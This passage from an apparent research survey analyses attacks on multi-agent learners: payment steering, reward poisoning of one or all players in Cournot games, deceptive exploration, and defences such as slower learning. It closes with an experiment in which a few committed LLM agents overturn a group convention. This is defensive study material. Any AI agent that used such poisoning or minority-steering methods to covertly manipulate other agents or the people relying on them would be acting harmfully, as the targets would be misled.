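| Learner keeps to the target | $\beta$ | $1+\beta$ |
| Learner departs | 0 | 0 |

The large payment makes a learner's target action better than its alternatives when other learners depart from the target. When the others play their target actions, the learner already can't gain by deviating, because the target is an equilibrium, and the small bonus $\beta$ breaks any tie. The target action is therefore dominant by at least $\beta$.

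A larger bonus makes the learners depart from the target less often, but the outsider pays it in every round they play the target. With $n$ learners, $T$ rounds and regret of at most $R$, the best bonus is about $\beta=\sqrt{4nR/T}$. The average payment to each learner and the distance between average play and the target are then both at most $2\beta$. For two learners whose regret is $\sqrt{T}$, this bound is 0.18 after a million rounds and 0.06 after a hundred million. If the target is already a strict equilibrium, the outsider can drop the bonus and pay only when someone departs, so the average payment falls faster as $T$ grows.

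However, Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that the total must keep growing, because no fixed budget is enough against every group of no-regret learners. In their example, two learners have settled on one of two conventions and the outsider prefers the other. The learners can keep to their convention until the payments make that unprofitable, then return to it as soon as the payments stop. After an initial period, a budget of 1,000 can dislodge them at most 2,000 times, which is negligible in a long enough game.

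Steering is harder in games where players move in sequence and the outsider sees only their moves. A payment promised to a player for keeping to the target when someone else departs from it may apply only in situations the players seldom reach, so it has to be very large to influence them. For any fixed cap on payments, the paper gives a game where steering fails. Steering becomes possible if the cap can rise slowly with the length of the game. In most of the simulated benchmark games, a maximum payment of 8 or less was enough. To steer players to a random equilibrium, the outsider must also recommend actions, since payments alone can fail.

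### Payments and punishments

Zhang, Farina and colleagues need the target to be an equilibrium. Ma and colleagues can choose almost any target, including mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, and their cost per round also falls to zero. The results are compatible because the outsider studied by Zhang, Farina and colleagues can only pay the learners, and so cannot lower the payoff for departing from the target.

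Suppose a learner would gain $g$ by being the only one to leave the target. If it plays the target in nearly every round and is paid less than $g$ per round on average, it would have earned more by always playing the alternative, because payments for the alternative can't be negative. Its regret would then grow in proportion to the number of rounds, but a no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than that. The outsider must therefore pay the learner at least $g$ per round on average for as long as it wants the target to last.

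The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. The target is mutual cooperation, and the redesign uses $\rho=1$.

| Learner's action | Original payoff | With payments | After redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a cooperator | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Defects against a cooperator | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Cooperates with a defector | 0 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Defects against a defector | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outsider who can only pay has to raise the reward for cooperation to 5, plus a small margin, which costs 4 per round, or 4 million over a million rounds. The redesigner lowers the reward for betrayal to 2.5 and leaves mutual cooperation alone. If each learner has a regret of 1,000, each defects at most 2,000 times. A round with one defector requires payoff changes totaling 6, so the changes over the whole attack total at most 24,000.

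How much the attacker must change the payoffs at the target depends on how much a learner can still gain by departing under the harshest punishment available. In this prisoner's dilemma, a redesigner can turn the gain into a loss, so it never has to change the payoffs at the target. In rock-paper-scissors, it can reduce the gain to exactly 0, and a fading bonus is then enough. In Liu and Lai's two-step game, a gain of 0.44 remains. An outsider who cannot punish has to offset the whole gain, unless the target is an equilibrium, where a learner gains nothing by departing.

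A permanent payment may still be worthwhile. A benefactor who valued mutual cooperation at 6 per round would benefit overall by paying 4. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) study an outsider who weighs its own benefit against its payments. They describe the best arrangement as a correlated equilibrium with payments. They prove that, against some no-regret learners, any advantage per round that an outsider could gain over this arrangement vanishes over time.

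### Steering without knowing the learners

These payment schemes assume that the outsider knows the game, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues show how the outsider can use payments to work out the learners' payoffs. The obvious method, raising the payment for an action until the learner switches to it, is unreliable because a no-regret learner reacts to its whole history and may take a long time to respond to a new offer.

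Their method instead keeps lowering the payment for the action the learner is choosing and raising it for the alternatives. If a learner earns 0.8 from one action and 0.2 from the other, the average payments approach 0.7 and 1.3. Both actions are then worth 1.5, and the 0.6 gap between the payments shows how far apart the original payoffs were.

With several learners, the attacker measures one learner's payoffs at a time. It signals an action to each of the others and pays them well for following it. Ten learners with two actions each require 5,120 measurements, one for each learner and each combination of the others' actions. The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of learners. The paper also proves that any method that learns the full game needs a number of rounds at least roughly proportional to the number of joint actions.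 In large groups, an attacker who doesn't know the payoffs therefore loses much of the advantage of online attacks, unless it can find a target without learning the whole game.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) gives the outsider even less information, only the final outcome of each play. Its algorithm learns the game, computes an equilibrium and steers the players towards it all at once. The average payment shrinks at a rate of $T^{-1/8}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is very slow, since $T^{-1/8}$ is 0.32 after 10,000 rounds and still 0.1 after a hundred million.

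An outsider may instead know the game but not how the learners adjust. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, consider learners whose next policy depends only on their current policy and the rewards they face. The outsider has a list of possible learning rules but only one attempt at steering the real learners, because it can't reset them. It trains a steering strategy on simulations of every rule in the list. The strategy uses the learners' past reactions, so it can adapt as those reactions show which rule the learners follow.

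Their main example is a stag hunt. Two players each earn 5 if both hunt and 2 if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter earns 0 and the gatherer 4. Hunting is the better choice only if the other player hunts more than two-thirds of the time, so players who start out cautious drift towards gathering. A payment of slightly more than 2 for hunting makes hunting better whatever the other player does. If the players move gradually towards whichever action currently earns more, the outsider can stop paying once both hunt often enough, and they will keep hunting on their own. So a fixed budget is enough for these learners. The proof that a fixed budget can't be enough doesn't apply to them, because it relies on learners who return to their old convention when the payments stop.

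### Testing whether rewards can be poisoned cheaply

For a single learner, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give an exact test of whether the attack from the first section is possible. A convex program finds the largest margin that the attacker can create without changing the target's rewards, subject to a limit on the size of the changed rewards. If that margin isn't positive, they call the problem intrinsically robust, and at least one standard learning algorithm resists every attack of this kind without a special defence.

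Their claim that a margin of exactly zero is robust is less convincing, because their argument covers only attacks that leave the target's rewards alone, and fading changes alter them. Suppose, as in the example in the first section, that the rival action's reward is always twice the target's, and that the target's reward is 0. The attacker can't create a gap between the two without changing the target's reward. But it could lower the target's reward by a small, shrinking amount, which would lower the rival's by twice as much. Against a learner whose regret guarantee holds when rewards change over time, the total cost would be sublinear.

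Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also applied the test to standard reinforcement-learning benchmarks, after training a model to approximate each one with linear features. The environments that the test classified as robust were much harder to poison than the others, although the guarantee covers only the approximation, not the original environment.

The test doesn't extend directly to several learners. Liu and Lai's conditions for that case are sufficient but not necessary, so a game that fails them may still be open to an attack that needs little tampering and changes only rewards.

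## Corrupting one player, or a few, to move the rest

Most attackers in the previous section could alter every learner's payoffs. An attacker with one insider, or with access to a single trading program, has to rely on how the other learners react. Yao and colleagues show that this can work. Their attacker falsifies only the payoffs one learner observes. That learner changes its behaviour, and the others, who still receive true payoffs, adapt to the change.

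### Moving one learner's best response

The attack applies to strongly monotone games, in which each learner chooses a quantity, such as how much to produce or bid, instead of picking from a short list of actions. Write $x$ for everyone's choices and $v_i(x)$ for the rate at which learner $i$'s payoff rises as it increases its own choice. The game is strongly monotone if, for some $\beta>0$ and any two sets of choices $x$ and $x'$,

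$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i'-x_i)^\top\big(v_i(x')-v_i(x)\big)\ \le\ -\beta\,\|x'-x\|^2 .$$

For a single learner, this means that the more it already does, the less it gains by doing more. For several learners, it also means that their effects on each other's incentives are too weak to cancel out these diminishing returns. Such a game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, so the attacker doesn't have to predict which equilibrium the learners will select. The learners can reach it by trial and error even if each sees only its own payoff.

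The attacker picks a victim $k$ and a shift $\delta$. With $B_k$ for the victim's best response to the others' current choices $x_{-k}$, it reports the payoff

$$\tilde u_k(x_k,x_{-k})=u_k(x_k+\delta,x_{-k})-u_k(B_k,x_{-k})+u_k(B_k-\delta,x_{-k}).$$

The first term shifts the victim's payoff curve sideways so that it peaks at $B_k-\delta$ instead of $B_k$. The other two terms lower the curve until its peak lies on the original curve, so at the new best response the false payoff equals the true one and the attacker has nothing to change. If the corrupted game is still strongly monotone, the learners converge to its only equilibrium, and the attacker's changes to the payoff shrink as the learners approach it.

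The attack cost is the sum of these changes, and it depends on how fast the learners converge. With the fastest known methods for this setting, the mean squared distance from equilibrium after $t$ rounds shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$. Yao and colleagues prove that the expected attack cost over $T$ rounds is then at most proportional to $T^{5/6}$. More generally, if the mean of the $p$th power of the distance shrinks like $t^{-p\alpha}$, the expected cost is at most proportional to $T^{1-p\alpha/(p+1)}$. The fastest known methods have $p=2$ and $\alpha=1/4$.

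A shorter argument lowers the exponent from 5/6 to 3/4. The change in each round is at most proportional to the learners' distance from the new equilibrium. The mean distance can't exceed the square root of the mean squared distance, so it shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/4}$. Summed over $T$ rounds, the bound on the change grows as $T^{3/4}$. Over a million rounds, $T^{5/6}$ is 100,000 and $T^{3/4}$ is about 32,000, ignoring constant factors.

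The attacker must know the victim's payoff function and see what the other learners do in each round. It needs to know the other learners' payoffs only to predict where they will end up.

### Ten competing firms

The paper's main example is Cournot competition, in which firms decide how much of the same product to make and the price falls as total output rises. In the experiments, the price is 10 minus 0.05 times total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. Firm $i$'s profit is

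$$u_i(x)=x_i\Big(10-0.05\sum_j x_j\Big)-x_i .$$

Its best response is 90 minus half of its rivals' combined output. With ten firms, each makes 180/11, or about 16.4 units, in equilibrium.

Suppose the attacker lowers firm 1's best response by 2. In this game, the attacker's formula reduces to subtracting 0.2 from firm 1's reported profit for every unit above the new best response and adding 0.2 for every unit below it. Firm 1 then behaves as if each unit cost 1.2 to make instead of 1.

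If the rivals didn't react, firm 1 would cut its output to 14.4 units. But the cut raises the price, so the rivals produce more, which lowers firm 1's best response further. Output settles at 12.7 units for firm 1 and 16.7 for each rival. The table also shows what happens if the attacker raises firm 1's best response by 2 instead.

| | Firm 1's output | Each rival's output | Firm 1's true profit | Each rival's profit |
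|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.4 | 16.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Best response lowered by 2 | 12.7 | 16.7 | 10.6 | 14.0 |
| Best response raised by 2 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 12.8 |

When the attacker lowers firm 1's output, each rival earns 0.6 more per round, so the rivals have no reason to resist even if they discover the attack. Firm 1 loses 2.7 per round but would struggle to see why. Given what its rivals now produce, raising its output from 12.7 to the optimal 14.7 would earn it only 0.2 more. The rest of its loss comes from its rivals producing more.

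When the attacker raises firm 1's output, firm 1 gains, because it acts like a leader that has committed to a high output and its rivals respond by producing less. Firm 1 therefore has no reason to complain about the attack. The rivals lose, but their own data are accurate, so checking them wouldn't help. The ten firms' combined profit falls from 133.9 to 131.2. Yao and colleagues also found that welfare fell when they raised one firm's best response by 10.

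### Larger groups

With $n$ firms, a shift of $\delta$ moves the victim's output by $2n\delta/(n+1)$ and each rival's by $2\delta/(n+1)$ in the opposite direction, as long as every output stays within its limits. An attacker with one victim can therefore choose how far the group moves, but can't choose a separate target for each firm, because each rival moves $1/n$ as far as the victim.

Yao and colleagues' general theorem guarantees a total movement of at least $2\delta/(n+1)$ in this game, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in output. For ten firms and a shift of 2, the guarantee is 0.36 and the true movement is 3.8. As firms are added, the guarantee and the effect on each rival both shrink like $1/n$, but the true total movement approaches 4, provided that no output reaches its limit.

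The researchers lowered one firm's best response by 10 in experiments with groups of 10, 50 and 100 firms. The total movement was smaller in larger groups, but this may be because each firm in a large group produces little to begin with and can't produce less than zero, so the result doesn't clearly confirm the guarantee. The table gives the exact results for this game.

| Firms | Output per firm before the attack | Output per rival once firm 1 stops producing | Total movement | Guaranteed movement |
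|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 17.1 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 3.53 | 3.60 | 3.6 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 1.78 | 1.80 | 1.8 | 0.20 |

A shift of 10 is also larger than the attacker needs. Once firm 1 has stopped producing, its new best response is a negative quantity, which it can't produce. The formula then requires the attacker to keep lowering firm 1's reported profit, by about 1 per round with ten firms and 9 per round with a hundred, so the total would eventually grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A shift of $90/n$ is just enough to make firm 1 stop, and the attacker can avoid this growth by not exceeding it.

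An appendix describes the same experiment with the best response raised by 10 instead of lowered. With an increase, the exact formula gives a total movement of 19 to 20 for all three group sizes, which wouldn't explain why the movement shrank.

Large groups are harder to move in some other games, such as a Tullock contest, where players spend effort to win a prize and each player's chance of winning depends on its share of the total effort. The victim's payoff curve bends more sharply in some places than in others, so a large shift could create a game that is no longer strongly monotone. The attacker therefore has to keep the shift small, and the guaranteed movement shrinks like $n^{-5/2}$. Going from 10 players to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 316, compared with about 10 in Cournot competition.

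### Partners and opponents

The firms' reactions help the attacker by turning a shift of 2 into a cut of 3.6. Conflict between learners can also make an attack less effective, as an invented game with two learners shows. The learners are partners in one version and opponents in the other, and in both versions learner 1's best response is half of learner 2's choice. As partners, both receive $-\tfrac12x_1^2+\tfrac12x_1x_2-\tfrac12x_2^2$. As opponents, learner 1 receives $-\tfrac12x_1^2+\tfrac12x_1x_2+\tfrac12x_2^2$ and learner 2 receives the negative of that. Without an attack, both learners choose 0 in either version.

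| Attacker lowers learner 1's best response by 1 | Learner 1's choice | Learner 2's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | −1.33 | −0.67 |
| Opponents | −0.8 | 0.4 |

When learner 1 moves down, a partner also moves down, which pulls learner 1 down further, while an opponent moves up, which pulls learner 1 back towards its starting point. The attacker makes the same change to learner 1's payoff for each unit of distance from its best response in both versions, but moves opponents 40% less than partners. Two Cournot firms, although competitors, would react as strongly as the partners do, because each cuts output when the other expands, and these reactions reinforce each other.

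### Poisoning every learner

Yao and colleagues also consider an attacker who can falsify every firm's payoffs. In Cournot competition, this attacker can move the outputs in any direction it likes, but some directions take much larger shifts than others. In the easiest direction, the outputs move by at least as much as the combined shift. To lower firm $i$'s output by $d_i$, it lowers that firm's best response by

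$$\delta_i=\tfrac12\Big(d_i+\sum_j d_j\Big).$$

A negative $d_i$ raises firm $i$'s output. Suppose the attacker wants five of the ten firms to make 2 units more and the other five to make 2 units less. These changes add up to zero, so the attacker needs to shift each best response by only 1. Making all ten firms produce 2 units less takes a shift of 11 for each firm, because each firm has an incentive to produce more when the others cut back. The attacker therefore has to change payoffs much more to make all the firms cut output, as a cartel would, than to make half of them produce more and half produce less.

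The attack cost for each firm is still sublinear. An attacker who can reach every firm can also use other methods, such as the redesign from the previous section, which makes the target dominant.

### Slower learning as a defence

Fast convergence makes the attack cheaper because the attacker pays only until the learners settle. Yao and colleagues therefore ask whether learners can protect themselves by learning more slowly. They study mirror descent with a self-concordant barrier, the fastest method available for these games, in which each learner adjusts its choice by an amount that shrinks over time. If the learning rate shrinks like $t^{-\phi}$ and the attacker's total changes stay below $T^\rho$, the mean squared distance from the true equilibrium after $T$ rounds is at most of the order

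$$\max\left\{T^{\phi-1},\ T^{-\phi},\ T^{\,\rho-(\phi+1)/2}\right\}.$$

The third term measures the damage from the false payoffs. It shrinks to zero as long as $\rho$ is below $(\phi+1)/2$, so it can still vanish under more corruption if the learning rate shrinks faster. The table shows the three settings in the experiments, and its last column follows from the convergence rates without an attack.

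| Learning rate shrinks like | Learners withstand total changes below | Extra rounds needed to halve the mean squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| $t^{-0.5}$ | $T^{0.75}$ | 4 times as many |
| $t^{-0.7}$ | $T^{0.85}$ | 10 times as many |
| $t^{-0.9}$ | $T^{0.95}$ | 1,024 times as many |

The protection slows learning. At the fastest setting, halving the remaining error takes four times as many rounds, so a group that reached a given accuracy in 1,000 rounds would need 4,000. At the slowest setting, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many rounds. The designer also has to estimate the attacker's budget in advance to choose the right setting.

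Slower learning does not rule out the attack, because the total change the attacker makes to payoffs still grows more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$. The paper's bounds on that total for the three settings are about $T^{0.83}$, $T^{0.90}$ and $T^{0.97}$. In simulations of about 17,500 rounds with ten firms, though, the attacker had to change payoffs more when the firms learned more slowly.

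Yao and colleagues leave open what happens when the total corruption is between what the learners can withstand and what their attack needs. At the fastest setting, this gap runs from $T^{0.75}$ to $T^{0.83}$. The shorter argument above lowers the required corruption to $T^{0.75}$, $T^{0.85}$ and $T^{0.95}$. If that argument and the paper's proof of the defence are both correct, the gap closes, and no other attack could shift these learners with total corruption that grows more slowly.

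Slow learning alone doesn't protect a group. An older method, multi-agent mirror descent, converges more slowly than the fastest method, but Yao and colleagues prove only that it withstands changes up to about $T^{0.67}$. The trade-off they prove for the fastest method comes from adjusting its learning rate.

An attacker who only wants to delay the learners can make much smaller changes in total. It can run the attack for the first $\sqrt T$ rounds and then stop, which adds about as much error as the learners would accumulate anyway while converging. Against the fastest learners, the changes total about $T^{5/12}$, or roughly 316 over a million rounds, again ignoring constants.

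### Misleading a learner about its own experiments

A player inside the game can shift the equilibrium without falsifying anyone's payoffs. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) studies a player that does this by exploiting how its rival explores.

A learner that sees only its own cost has to experiment. In each round, it adds a small random step to its planned choice and observes the cost. If steps in one direction tend to coincide with higher costs, it moves the other way. This works as long as the other players' random steps are unrelated to its own.

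Now suppose the deceiver gets a noisy hint of the victim's next step and adds a multiple $c$ of that hint to its own step. If the two were Cournot firms, the deceiver would produce more whenever the victim tried producing more. The price would fall, and the victim would conclude that extra output was unprofitable.

With $J_1$ for the victim's cost, its average estimate of how its cost changes with its own choice becomes

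$$\nabla_1J_1(x)+c\,\Gamma^\top\nabla_2J_1(x),$$

plus an error that shrinks with the size of the random steps. The first term is the correct one. The second is the effect of the deceiver's choice on the victim's cost, weighted by $\Gamma$, which measures how closely the hint tracks the victim's step. Smaller steps don't remove this second term. If $c$ is small enough for the distorted game to remain strongly monotone, the two players converge to the neighbourhood of a new point, which Tang and colleagues call a deceptive Nash equilibrium.

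Their numerical example has two players who divide demand between two shared resources and do worse when both use the same one. The deceiver receives the hint in only 75% of rounds, with added noise, and uses $c=0.8$.

| Demand on the two resources | Ordinary equilibrium | Deceptive equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 0.67 and 2.00 | 0.48 and 1.44 |
| Deceiver | 2.67 and 1.00 | 2.76 and 1.26 |

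The deceiver's cost falls by about 1.15. Putting the new choices into the victim's cost function shows that its cost rises by about 0.8.

Mohammadi and colleagues' attacker steers one learner by replacing a player's whole policy, while this deceiver changes only its random steps. But the deceiver must keep distorting them to maintain the new equilibrium. If the step size stays fixed, its total departure from honest exploration grows in proportion to the number of rounds, unlike the total manipulation in Yao and colleagues' attack. A larger $c$ can move the equilibrium further, but it also makes learning less accurate and restricts the deceiver's own choices more.

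Tang and colleagues tested three countermeasures, and each brought the players back close to the ordinary equilibrium:

- delaying the leaked hint by one round, so that it arrives too late to use;
- having the victim secretly reverse its step half the time after the leak;
- having the victim draw a new random step after the leak.

All three remove the link between the two players' steps in the same round. The last two require the victim to keep its final step private, so they would fail against a deceiver that could observe that step and react in time.

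The analysis covers two players in detail. Tang and colleagues note that in a larger group, the deception distorts only the victim's estimate. The other players would still adapt to the victim's new behaviour, as the rival firms do in the Cournot example.

### Defending against unknown members

Masking a random step helps only if the learner knows which channel is leaking. A more general defence would protect a group when nobody knows which members are corrupted. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) makes progress on this for agents that share a task and send their results to a central server, which combines them to learn how valuable each action is. It assumes that fewer than half of the agents are corrupted, but these can send anything. The goal is an estimate whose error still shrinks to zero as the agents collect more data.

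Honest agents with a shared task try to estimate the same quantities, so the server has a reason to distrust a report that differs sharply from the rest. In a game, differences are normal. A firm that makes 12.7 units when its rivals make 16.7 may be under attack, or it may have a unit cost of 1.2. Its rivals can't tell which from its output, because it would behave exactly the same way in either case.

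*Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) trains cooperative agents against an adversary that makes them malfunction at the worst moments. Its method converges to an equilibrium between the agents and a component that decides when the malfunctions happen. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) also concerns cooperative systems. ("Byzantine" is the standard term for participants that may behave arbitrarily.)

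Two papers study learners with separate interests. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that an attacker has altered a fraction of a dataset of human preferences, and computes an approximate Nash equilibrium from the corrupted dataset. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies risk-aware players who usually choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes. It proves that a change in payoffs moves their equilibrium by at most a proportional amount.

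Such a limit helps against small changes but wouldn't stop a determined attacker. The Cournot equilibrium already moves in proportion to the attacker's shift, and the attacker can choose a larger shift. None of these approaches gives learners with separate interests an equilibrium that stays in place when an unknown member is corrupted.

### Committed minorities among language models

Agents built on large language models can adapt to each other without retraining, because each can read a record of its past interactions. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested whether a few corrupted agents could overturn a convention in such a group.

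In each step of the experiment, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own points and could see its last few interactions, usually five, but wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group. Most groups had 24 agents, all running the same model.

Ashery and colleagues started each group with everyone using the same letter and then added committed agents that always used the other one. They counted the convention as overturned when 95% of recent interactions were matches again. For most models, this had to happen within 30 rounds of play across the group.

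The share of committed agents needed varied widely. With Llama 3, as few as 2% were enough, or one agent in a group of 48. With Llama 2, it took as many as 67%, or 16 of 24. With Llama 3.1, the group abandoned one of the letters without any committed agents. Earlier experiments with people had suggested a threshold of about 25%, and theoretical models a threshold between 10% and 40%.

Much of the variation came from the letters themselves. Every model had a strong letter, which groups tended to settle on, and a weak one, which a smaller minority could overturn. This preference could develop even when individual agents chose evenly at first. In one test, a Llama 3.1 agent's history showed that it had tried each letter once and failed to match both times. The agent next chose M 85% of the time when its partner had most recently used M, but chose Q only 45% of the time when its partner had most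 recently used Q.

The payoffs alone would predict the same threshold for both letters. An agent does better by switching only if more than half of its partners use the new letter. In a group of 24, that requires 12 committed agents if everyone else responds perfectly to the whole group. A short memory can lower the threshold. If a quarter of an agent's partners are committed, it will meet committed agents in at least three of five interactions about 10% of the time. An agent that followed the majority of its recent partners would then switch and could help persuade others. But this can't explain how one agent in 48 could succeed, so the model's bias towards a letter must have been the main reason.

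The committed agents try to change which existing equilibrium the group plays. Yao and colleagues' attacker creates a new equilibrium, whereas both letters were already strict equilibria of the letter game as its payoffs define it. The attackers' losses also follow a different pattern. A committed agent loses 150 points each time it fails to match, but once the group has switched, it matches everyone and loses nothing. If the committed minority is too small, the group settles into a mixture of the two letters and the committed agents keep losing points.

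This is only partly an equilibrium attack, because Ashery and colleagues didn't show that the agents were choosing best responses. The Llama 3.1 agents abandoned a convention even though none of them could have gained by abandoning it alone. An attacker who solved the letter game would have forecast that model's behavior wrongly, and would have needed to run copies of it to find the real threshold.

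The agents also had no conflicting interests, met at random and had no reason to prefer either letter. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the thresholds may differ for newer ones. Ashery and colleagues suggest testing groups that mix several models, where a letter that is strong for one model could be weak for another.
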